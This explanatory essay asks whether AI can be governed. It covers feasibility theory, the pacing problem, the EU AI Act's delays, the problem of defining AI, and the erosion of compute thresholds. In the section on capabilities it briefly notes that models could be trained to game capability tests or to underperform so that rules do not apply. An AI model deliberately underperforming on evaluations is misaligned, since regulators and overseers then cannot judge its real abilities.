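# Arguments that AI cannot be governed, and how to tell when they are sound

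## What does it mean to say that AI governance cannot work?

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, standards, supervision and binding company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many people doubt that it can succeed. Some say legislation moves too slowly for the technology, or that nobody can define AI well enough to write a rule about it. Others expect developers to move abroad and rival states to carry on regardless. Such an argument is an intractability argument when it concludes that capable actors would very probably fail to reach a governance goal even if they seriously tried.

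Some of the people who would have to govern AI believe it cannot be governed. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, industry representatives described the technology's advance as unstoppable. Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded that attempts to pause or curb it were unfeasible, although he knew that a range of experts had called for them. Voters are doubtful too. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Fox News polling in which 36% were confident in 2026 that the federal government could properly regulate AI, down from 39% in 2023. A CBS News poll found that most Americans doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI. Some people who work on AI risk make a broader claim, that neither a treaty nor national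 legislation in any country is possible and that law is the wrong tool.

The Fox News figure is about what the government can do, while the CBS News figure is about what it will do. A respondent could reasonably answer the two questions differently, and the phrase "can't work" blurs several other distinctions of this kind.

### Impossible, improbable, too costly, harmful

Someone who says that a rule for AI can't work may mean that success is impossible, that it is improbable, that it would cost too much, or that the rule would do harm. These claims need different evidence, and they can conflict. *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* summarises the economist's case against extensive regulation of AI, which appeals to the history of such attempts. He may or may not be right, but a regulation must have some effect to do harm, so the claim that it would do harm conflicts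 with the claim that it would have no effect.

Experts can distinguish what is unlikely from what is undesirable when a survey requires them to. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a policy Delphi, a survey conducted in rounds, in which European experts rated statements about the future of AI policy separately for probability and desirability. Most considered robust global governance by the end of the decade highly desirable but rated its probability considerably lower. They also thought it rather unlikely that governments would significantly restrict ever larger models for safety reasons, though neither rating means that the outcome is impossible.

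Other writing mixes these claims. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which treats AI governance as a coordination failure, calls limits on energy investment "economically and politically infeasible" because energy has other legitimate uses, which is an argument about cost. The same paper calls verification through energy monitoring "structurally impossible" because energy infrastructure serves every kind of customer. That premise supports a weaker claim, that an inspector who saw only electricity use would have trouble telling whether a site was training a model or doing something else. An inspector who could also examine the chips would find it easier to tell.

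Philosophers who study feasibility have divided along similar lines. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, sorts their theories into those based on cost, on probability and on possibility, and rejects the cost-based ones because even a ruinously costly plan can deserve consideration if the alternatives are worse. But people do call plans infeasible because of their costs. Wiens, in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, quotes a former Indian civil servant, Prodipto Ghosh, who said it was "not feasible" for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases, because growth would suffer. Southwood answers such cases with experiments run with Matthew Lindauer, in which people resisted calling a very costly plan feasible, but the resistance could disappear once someone stated the costs openly. This suggests that people often say "infeasible" to imply that a plan is very costly.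 Anyone who calls an AI rule infeasible in this sense should compare its costs with those of having no rule.

Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, holds that calling an action infeasible marks it as unfit for deliberation. People who think a plan infeasible drop it without even deciding against it, whereas they would go on debating a plan they thought too expensive. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, objects that such judgements serve several functions and that no single one defines them. On either view, these judgements can be abused. People have long dismissed reforms as impossible or utopian, and one form of this habit is known as the futility thesis.

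### Success if one tries

Much of the recent literature starts from Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*. They treat feasibility as a relation between agents, their actions, the outcomes they pursue and the historical context, and they propose two tests. A categorical test asks whether anything strictly rules the outcome out. A comparative test asks how probable the outcome is, given that the agent tries. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, puts her own version into symbols. For an outcome O:

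- O is feasible at all if P(O | A) > 0 for at least one action A that some agent has available.
- O is feasible to the degree P(O | A*), where A* is the available action that gives O its best chance.

Hard constraints determine the result of the categorical test. Logic and the laws of nature are hard constraints for everyone at all times. Others are hard only for a time or only for some agents. For example, a construction project cannot exceed the absolute limits of its budget and workforce, and a person who speaks one language cannot speak a second today, though she can enrol in a class. Soft constraints make success less likely but not impossible. Lawford-Smith's main examples are economic systems, entrenched institutions and culture. She illustrates how the parts fit together with a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. A fruit-pickers' union can bring in the harvest but a single picker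 can't, so feasibility depends on the agent even when the outcome and deadline are the same.

Few political proposals fail the categorical test, so anyone who calls AI governance strictly impossible has a heavy burden of proof. Wiens thinks the test is too lax. He argues that money, institutions and technology also have hard limits, and that an outcome is feasible only if people could reach it with the resources they have or could develop from those. This philosophical disagreement matters less for policy, because both accounts lead us to examine the same facts about what an actor could muster by a given date.

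Difficulty is also different from infeasibility. Lawford-Smith gives the example of a man who could stage an entire opera to save his marriage. It would take all his time and money, but it is feasible. Putting everything on black at a casino is easy, but it fails to double one's money slightly more often than not. A law could likewise exhaust a regulator's staff and still be feasible.

Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, assumes that success must be at least 50% likely for a goal to count as feasible, but says the right figure may be higher or lower. The concept of feasibility does not set a threshold, and an unlikely goal can be worth pursuing when the benefit would be large. A workable definition for AI governance, then, is that a goal is feasible if a named actor who tried to reach it would be likely enough to succeed, to a stated degree and by a stated date.

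### "Cannot" and "will not"

The condition about trying matters because an agent may be able to do something it will almost certainly not do. Southwood notes, for example, that Australia is almost certain not to invade Tuvalu, but it could. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) argues that a person can do something if, were she to try and not give up, she would tend to succeed. His example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and says he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Bill's selfishness does not excuse him, and it would not excuse him even if everyone shared it. Likewise, a legislature that could pass an AI law but prefers not to is not excused by its unwillingness.

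Some cases are harder. Southwood imagines the swimmer Michael Phelps with a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he cannot even try to save a drowning person, though he would succeed if he tried. Many people would say that the rescue is not feasible for him. A governing coalition that would collapse as soon as it discussed AI regulation may be close to the same position.

Estlund's thesis is about what justice requires, but he concedes a point that matters a great deal for policy, which is that an institutional proposal is "worthless" if it ignores how people will actually behave. He borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it, but will never write it if he accepts. Many philosophers conclude that Procrastinate ought not to accept. A treaty that its parties would sign and then ignore has the same structure, and saying that they could comply if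 they tried is a poor defence of it.

Whether unwillingness makes a project infeasible depends on who is unwilling and whose project it is. Lawford-Smith judges what is feasible for an agent by ignoring that agent's own motivation but counting everyone else's. Lifting North Korea's exit restrictions is therefore highly feasible for Kim Jong-un, but accommodating North Korean immigrants is not very feasible for Australia, because Kim would have to act first. Similarly, "China will never agree" is relevant to what the US government can achieve, but it does not excuse the Chinese government. The awkward result is that each government can truthfully call a treaty infeasible because of the other, even when their two refusals are the only obstacle.

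Stemplowska shows that a collective action can be infeasible even if it would probably succeed if everyone tried. If everyone able to touch their own nose tried to do so next Tuesday, they would very likely succeed. But this is not feasible, because billions of people have no way to learn of the plan or agree on it. She also describes two people in separate rooms who cannot communicate. Each has 1,000 numbered buttons, and they can save a life only by pressing the same number. Both are willing, but if they choose at random, their chance of success is one in a thousand.

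Wiens adds fear to the problem of coordination. Even decent agents may hold back when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will cooperate. He suggests that international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars for this reason. An AI developer or a government that would gladly slow down if others did may face the same constraint. The constraint is real, but people can work to ease it. Wiens allows that a society can use technological and institutional resources to change what its members are motivated to do, and inspection regimes exist largely to make going first less dangerous. Stemplowska proposes counting a refusal as mere unwillingness whenever some conceivable incentive would overcome it. She counts even immortality as an incentive, which is too generous for a negotiator, who needs an incentive that somebody can offer.

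### Some technical terms

A few technical terms recur in disputes about what governments can control. A current AI model is physically a very large file of numbers, called its weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model does well on its training data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can do it. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer lets anyone download. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

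Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in the training data, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some laws set a compute threshold, above which extra duties apply. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP as one marker of a model that may pose systemic risk. Compute attracts regulators because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts it, it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" in ways that a model's abilities and training data are not. Chips take up space, a seller can refuse to supply them, and an inspector can count them. But compute is still a proxy, and a model's abilities can improve without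 more of it.

### One slogan, three claims

"AI cannot be regulated" is neither true nor false until it specifies who would regulate AI, what they would do, and by when. "Regulated" could mean anything from a labelling duty to a worldwide ban. Optimists leave out the same details. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) reviews a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who wants to overcome "epistemic and political pessimism" about AI governance, and finds the word "we" in it more than 400 times. Chesterman objects that no such "we" exists, because states hold power over markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs, while a few companies decide what to build and when to release it. These actors may have little incentive to work toward the same goal.

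Once someone fills in the gaps, the slogan becomes several claims with different answers. For example, it is false that the European Union cannot place binding legal duties before 2027 on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in its market. The Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, and duties for providers of such models have applied since August 2025. A claim about a more demanding degree of success would need a separate answer. *Governing rapid technological change* reports experts' views on whether the Act's risk-based approach would prove future-proof as models grow more capable: 34% leaned towards likely, 24% towards unlikely, and 43% chose the middle of the scale.

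Suppose the claim is that the United States government cannot, by the end of 2027, delete every copy of a popular open-weight model that people around the world have already downloaded. For practical purposes this is true, because the copies sit on private drives in many countries and nobody has a list of them. It doesn't follow that a government could not have stopped the release, or cannot stop the next one.

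A third version is that the United States and China cannot, by 2030, agree on a cap on training compute and check each other's compliance. Whether this is true is an open question, which depends on how well inspectors could track chips and whether each side could be sure enough of the other to go ahead. The European experts' low probability for robust global governance does not settle it, because they were forecasting what will happen, while feasibility concerns what would happen if both governments seriously tried.

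Eight intractability arguments recur in debates about AI, and each depends on a premise that one can examine apart from its conclusion.

| Argument | Key premise |
|---|---|
| The law is too slow (the pacing problem) | AI changes faster than legislators and regulators can adapt |
| Nobody can define AI | Any legal definition will miss dangerous systems or sweep in ordinary software |
| Developers will move (regulatory arbitrage) | Relocating or restructuring costs a developer less than complying |
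| Computing power and models will spread | Hardware gets cheaper and weights are easy to copy, so control over a few suppliers soon fails |
| Rivals will not stop | Whoever holds back loses to a competitor who does not |
| Nobody can verify an agreement | Cheating is too easy to hide, or inspection too intrusive to accept |
| Mathematics rules it out | Theorems about what no procedure can decide or guarantee carry over to the governance of AI |
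| The political opposition is too strong | Companies and their allies can block or hollow out any serious rule |

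## Is AI moving too fast for the law?

People who say that the law is too slow for AI are applying an older argument, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018): "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Marchant (2011) had already described the problem at length in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*. Many statutes rest on the assumption that science and technology will stand still, and the institutions that could update them are getting slower. Legislatures return to a subject only after years or decades, often because a crisis forces them to. American agencies must do more and more analysis before they can issue a rule, and courts follow old precedents.

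One of his examples is the Delaney Clause of 1958, in which the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. At the time, legislators thought carcinogens were rare. Researchers soon found evidence that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did not update the clause until 1996.

Marchant thought it unrealistic to slow science down, but he did not conclude that law must fail. Instead, he proposed ways to speed law up, including expiry dates for statutes, scheduled reviews and independent bodies with the power to change rules. He also accepted that a law can come too early, and thought in 2011 that it was still too early for rules on nanotechnology.

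### Too early to know, too late to act

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made a related argument about timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and by the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was cars. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used them, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

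Collingridge offered remedies for his dilemma and did not mean it as a proof that control is impossible, though it can sound like one. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies whose faults people can correct later, and to avoid depending on a few very large installations. Genus and Stirling complain that many who cite the dilemma ignore this advice.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, compares the dilemma with several decades of experience. It finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real, but that history refutes the claim that control is completely futile. One reason is that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory, for example, may emit pollutants that chemists already understand. Regulators also largely caught up on car pollution after letting millions of dirty cars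 onto the road.

AI is a less favourable case. The article lists kinds of risk that have been hard to manage, including risks with newly discovered causes, risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and risks from loosely defined technologies such as AI. People also take up AI products quickly. According to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. Once regulators learn what a product does, they therefore have less time to act before millions of people rely on it.

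### Noticing, legislating, enforcing

Officials may be slow to notice that a technology matters, legislators to pass a law about it, and regulators to enforce that law. All three delays have affected the European Union's AI Act.

OpenAI released GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, ten months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the proposal dealt only with AI systems designed for specific purposes. The Council and the European Parliament, which amend and adopt EU laws, later added a chapter on general-purpose models. They were still arguing about the most capable ones in the last weeks of negotiations in December 2023. The slow legislative process gave them time to correct the omission. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, the Act would have had no chapter on the models behind ChatGPT.

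The Act entered into force in August 2024, 40 months after the proposal. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply later, and companies were supposed to have technical standards to follow by then. A company that meets these standards is legally presumed to comply with the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and an extension to August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

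By then legislators had postponed the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, refers to the "delayed preparation of standards". Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only gave Brussels more time and left the Act's excessive demands in place. Peter Norwood of the advocacy group Finance Watch raised the opposite objection, telling Euronews (2025) that someone could be denied a loan because of a biased model without knowing it.

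These postponements are weak evidence for the pacing problem. Their immediate cause was that the standards bodies were late, though rapid progress in AI may have made the standards harder to write. The amendment itself went through quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). In those eight months legislators also tightened the Act by banning, from December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

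The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it confirmed that the standards were ready. The Council and the Parliament chose fixed dates instead, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the EU will have to apply the rules without them or amend the Act again.

China's regulators acted faster. On 25 November 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media, which among other things required synthetic content to be labelled. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, sees this as a striking example of rapid obsolescence, because ChatGPT made the November rules and even their vocabulary outdated. But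 the regulators filled the gap in less than nine months, and they kept the labelling duty: the 2023 measures require providers to label generated images and video under the deep synthesis rules. China could move this fast partly because its regulators issued both sets of rules without a vote in the legislature.

### The arithmetic of delay

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the technology changes. One measure of AI progress is task length, the time a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models can complete. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/4) over a delay of L months.

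At a doubling time of four months, task length would have grown by a factor of 1,024 in the 40 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force. Legislators can let the Commission change non-essential parts of a law by a delegated act, which avoids the full legislative procedure. If such an update took six months, task length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in that time.

The results depend heavily on the assumed rate. If the doubling time is eight months instead of four, the factor for the 40 months falls from 1,024 to 32. Rules that are updated often still lag somewhat. If officials start a review every 12 months and each review takes six, the evidence behind a rule is six months old when the rule takes effect and 18 months old just before the rule is replaced. With a four-month doubling time, 18 months is four and a half doublings, or a factor of about 23.

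The same calculation allows a comparison of how quickly governments responded to ChatGPT:

| Response | Months after ChatGPT's release | Doublings, at one every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Italy temporarily bans ChatGPT | 4 | 1 |
| China's generative AI measures take effect | 8.5 | about 2 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models apply | 32 | 8 |
| The EU can fine the providers of those models | 44 | 11 |

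### Which rules go out of date

Italy acted fastest because it needed no new law. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Italian data protection authority used the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU had adopted in 2016. That law requires whoever decides how to process personal data to achieve certain outcomes, whatever technology they use. For example, the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch regulator rejected this defence.

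A rule goes out of date as fast as the technology changes only if it refers to the feature that is changing, as a compute threshold does. Marchant's chapter gives another example. In 1990 Congress gave American states duties that grew stricter the further a state exceeded the existing ozone limit, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and revision followed. Congress could have avoided this by referring to whatever limit was in force at the time. In his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Andrew Askland writes more generally that rules often address a "snapshot" of a technology that is moving away from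 them.

Other duties don't depend on such a snapshot. A company required to report serious incidents or compensate the people it harms must do so whether its models can complete hour-long or month-long tasks. Licensing falls in between, because the duty to obtain a licence can stay the same for decades while the tests applicants must pass need regular revision. A regulator can revise them if the statute gives it the power.

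These duties still become outdated. Liability often depends on what someone could have foreseen, and Reed and colleagues argue that this test is harder to apply when an AI agent chooses its own means to a goal. Investigating one failure may also reveal little about what the agent will do next, which makes supervision after the event less useful. Even where data protection law strictly requires an outcome, the requirement becomes closer to a duty of diligence in practice, because regulators publish guidance and are more lenient with companies that follow it.

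Giving regulators more power to update rules also has a political drawback, since elected representatives decide less. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council keep some control because they can block a delegated act or take the power back.

### Do officials know enough?

Even a regulator with enough time may lack the expertise. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined four common proposals for the United States and found technical and institutional obstacles to each:

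- Disclosure rules may require information that developers have no way to collect, and an agency needs skilled staff to verify what it receives.
- Registration criteria may not track risk. An agency could also face a very large number of entries while some developers evade the register.
- Licensing requires a safety standard, which is hard to write for a model with many uses. It may also protect large companies from competition.
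- Auditing requires agreed criteria and independent auditors, and it is expensive. When the essay appeared, no federal agency had the position or the resources to do it.

Government spending would remove some of these obstacles. Congress could fund an auditing agency and pay salaries that attract engineers. Neuillé traces part of the expertise gap to the fact that private companies have paid for almost all AI development, whereas governments helped to build the internet, and he sees the new AI safety institutes as a way to close the gap. More staff would not help with tasks for which no reliable method exists. The essay's examples of such tasks include marking AI-generated text so that others can detect it and explaining why a modern model made a particular decision.

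Guha and colleagues use these findings to argue against rushing into heavy regulation, but they do not reject regulation altogether. They recommend starting with measures such as adverse event reporting, in which companies tell the government when something goes wrong. A reporting requirement goes out of date slowly, and officials learn about the technology from the reports.

### Is "lag" the right word?

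Some legal scholars think the image of law trailing behind technology is misleading. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses separates four problems that can follow technological change: there may be no rule for a new risk, lawyers may be unsure how an old rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, and a rule may lose its purpose. These call for different remedies, and a new statute is only one of them. A court can settle how an old rule applies, for example.

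In *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018), Meg Leta Jones objects to the assumption that technology is an outside force that law can only react to. Law also influences what people build and how they use it.

The early history of genetic engineering supports Jones's point. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safety, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded. For some experiments, the guidelines required bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, so researchers bred them. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s as evidence of safety accumulated.

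The 16-month gap between the meeting and the guidelines did little damage because scientists had held back the experiments that worried them most. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as a case in which officials knew very little but had strong means of control, because public money paid for the research and the scientists formed a small, close network. The article also acknowledges that everyone may have been lucky. A government today would have less influence over AI companies than the NIH had over those scientists, because the companies do not depend on its grants.

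### How late is policy now?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes that governments have fallen behind but can still act. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worries that recent policy actions are "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. At the four-month doubling rate, a year is three doublings, or a factor of eight.

Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, and Anthropic's policy has been one response to it. In 2023 and 2024, he says, nobody knew enough about the risks to write good detailed rules. The company therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose safety information, so that legislators could learn what to regulate. He now wants independent experts to test the largest models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants the government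 to have the power to block a model that fails.

Amodei says that Congress can take several years to act, but also that policy should address the dangers emerging today and not get ahead of them. A law written that way could be years out of date when it takes effect. His proposal would also limit the power to block models to those four dangers, so Congress would have to legislate again if a fifth appeared. He reasonably wants such limits to prevent arbitrary or politically biased decisions, but they make the law slower to adapt.

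### Where the argument succeeds

The pacing problem is a sound objection to statutes that list particular capabilities, techniques or numbers and that only a legislature can update. If a law takes ten doublings to pass, its list will probably be out of date when it takes effect. A statute can avoid this problem by setting general duties and letting a regulator revise the details, provided the regulator has the staff to do so.

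The argument that AI is moving too fast for the law is stronger for some harms than for others. Late regulation of car pollution worked because the damage built up gradually and regulators could still reduce it. A bank that used a biased credit model can correct the model and compensate the applicants. But if someone used an AI model to help make a pathogen and released it, liability afterwards would not contain the outbreak. Rules against that kind of harm have to be in place before it happens, when officials may not yet know what to require.

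In such cases a government can try to pause the activity until it knows more, as biologists did with recombinant DNA research in 1974. Marchant considered this highly unlikely for technologies with great economic or military value, and recombinant DNA had little of either when the biologists paused.

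## Can AI be defined well enough to regulate?

A law that pauses or licenses an activity has to define that activity. Computer scientists have never agreed on what intelligence is, so some people conclude that no legal definition of artificial intelligence can work. A broad definition would cover ordinary software, while a narrow one would miss dangerous systems.

US federal law defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for human-defined objectives. The essay *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing* points out that Microsoft Word's autocorrect from almost 20 years ago would qualify.

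In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) turns this complaint into a test. He derives six requirements for a legal definition from constitutional principles and good legislative practice:

- It must not be over-inclusive, which means covering cases that don't need regulation given the law's purpose.
- It must not be under-inclusive, which means leaving out cases that do.
- It must be precise enough to show clearly whether a case falls under it.
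- People without expert knowledge should be able to understand it.
- Courts and officials should be able to apply it easily, using information they normally have.
- It should be flexible enough to survive technical progress.

Schuett finds that existing definitions of AI fail the first three requirements and clearly meet only the last. For example, a definition based on achieving goals covers harmless game-playing programs but leaves out a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians.

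Lawyers' standard reply comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In 1958 he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a bicycle or a toy car is one. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubtful cases. Officials can enforce the rule against cars without a complete definition of "vehicle", and courts can settle the doubtful cases.

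Schuett answers that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is close to the extreme. Leaving the problem to the courts would only change who has to solve it. AI also differs from Hart's park in a more basic way, because the clearest cases of vehicles are also the ones that endanger people, whereas a chess program is clearly AI and endangers nobody. Even a perfectly precise definition of AI would therefore cover the wrong things, which is a good reason to write rules about something else, as Schuett recommends.

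### What a rule can refer to instead

Schuett advises legislators to start from the risk they want to reduce and then describe its source by technique, use or capability. Legislators can combine these, as in a rule for police facial recognition systems that rely on a particular kind of machine learning. Recent laws also refer to the developer's size and to training compute.

| Basis of the rule | Example | Main weakness |
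|---|---|---|
| Technique | Systems trained by reinforcement learning | Covers harmless systems, and techniques change |
| Use | Facial recognition by police | Fits poorly with models that have no fixed use |
| Capability | Making decisions with legal effects without human involvement | Dangerous abilities are hard to measure |
| Developer size | Annual revenue above $500 million | Misses small developers of powerful models |
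| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Ignores improvements after training |

*Regulating "AI" Is Confusing* favours rules about how AI is used. Fraud is illegal whatever tools the fraudster uses, and the US Food and Drug Administration already oversees AI in medicine. Such rules work well when a known use causes the harm and a person is responsible for it. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer can't list them all in advance.

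Capabilities are closer to the risk itself. Schuett considers them easy to define precisely, but his examples are simple, such as whether a machine can physically act on its surroundings. Whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is harder to establish, because the answer depends on how hard the testers try. Leicht adds in *A Moving Target* that developers could train a model to do well on the tests, or make it underperform so that a rule does not apply.

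### Two compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists this threshold as still in force in September 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached the threshold, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold. It can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its results on capability tests and its reach in the EU market.

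California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses both compute and revenue thresholds. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue threshold exempts universities and start-ups from these duties, but also a wealthy laboratory that has no products yet.

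*Regulating "AI" Is Confusing*, written while California was debating an earlier bill, SB 1047, calls such compute thresholds arbitrary. It notes that Meta trained a Llama model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold, and says there is no sign that the model could cause a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to using compute to measure danger, but it is less persuasive against using compute to decide which models need closer examination. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

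### Why compute thresholds erode

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less training compute, so a fixed compute threshold covers a shrinking share of dangerous models. Three other developments also make the threshold less effective.

The first is reasoning at inference. Since late 2024, developers have released models that work through a problem at length before answering. Users can also run a model many times and keep the best answer. Both methods use computing power that doesn't count as training compute. Ansari estimates that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training FLOP in a model that answers immediately may require only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute at inference, which would put that model below both thresholds.

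Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a model with 30 billion weights has already trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training it on another 10 billion tokens of a larger model's reasoning adds only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The preamble to the AI Act also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but in this example the total would still be well below 10²⁵ FLOP.

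Finally, people can improve what a model does without changing the model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls such improvements "non-model gains". It counts reasoning at inference as one of them, and reports that one new technique let a model with 4 billion weights match larger reasoning models. It also describes "systems gains", which come from connecting a model to tools or to other models. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown security flaw. "Asset gains" come from resources that the developer does not have, such as a government's classified data on software vulnerabilities.

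Outsiders can often add these improvements cheaply after release, so the developer's earlier tests will miss some of them. Goemans and colleagues therefore want to supplement rules about models with rules about companies, systems built on models, AI agents and cloud providers. They admit, for example, that rules about companies do little about open-weight models and that monitoring cloud customers raises privacy concerns.

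They also acknowledge that many of the most impressive system-level gains came with models at or near the frontier. A compute threshold therefore still covers many of the models that matter most, but it is less and less informative about what people can do with models below it.

### Aiming at a moving target

Leicht thinks the problem goes beyond compute. Writing the day after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, he complained that each new law targets a technical paradigm that has already passed. For example, when EU legislators added general-purpose models to the AI Act, they relied on compute thresholds and pre-release duties, just before developers turned to inference and frequent updates. He considers two alternatives inadequate. Transparency rules suit any paradigm but are too modest for the largest risks. Rules that apply only once a model passes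 some test depend on tests that developers can manipulate, and they win politicians little credit. Leicht still opposed the moratorium, but he concluded that nobody yet knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively.

In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) interprets the same history more favourably. His organisation, the Future of Life Institute, warned about the gap for general-purpose models in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and legislators closed it before adopting the Act. They also left the details to a code of practice, which officials can update without reopening the law. Uuk helped shape these provisions and has an interest in defending them, but the code does address part of Leicht's complaint. Leicht's examples, like the pacing problem, count mainly against technical descriptions that only a legislature can change.

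### What vague definitions cost

Legislators have regulated other fields with far vaguer definitions than a FLOP threshold. The US Securities Act of 1933 covers any "investment contract", a term that Congress did not define. In 1946 the Supreme Court held that the Act applied to the W. J. Howey Company, which sold plots in Florida citrus groves and offered to tend the trees and sell the fruit. The Court reasoned that buyers invested money in a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's work. Courts have since applied this Howey test to schemes that nobody foresaw in 1933, including some sales of cryptocurrency.

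That flexibility means courts can take years to settle what a definition covers. In December 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Ripple, a cryptocurrency company, for selling unregistered securities. In 2023 a judge held that Ripple's direct sales to institutions were securities transactions but that its sales on exchanges were not. The case ended only in August 2025, after 56 months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would double 14 times in that period.

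US drug law provides a closer parallel to compute thresholds. In the 1980s chemists evaded the list of banned drugs by slightly altering the molecules. Congress responded in 1986 by extending the ban to substances "substantially similar" to listed drugs in chemical structure and effect, if the seller intends people to consume them. Prosecutors no longer had to wait for the government to list each new drug, but they had to argue that it was similar to a listed one, often with expert witnesses on both sides. In 1992 a federal court in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to one substance. In 2015 the Supreme Court made convictions harder by requiring prosecutors to prove what the defendant knew about the drug.

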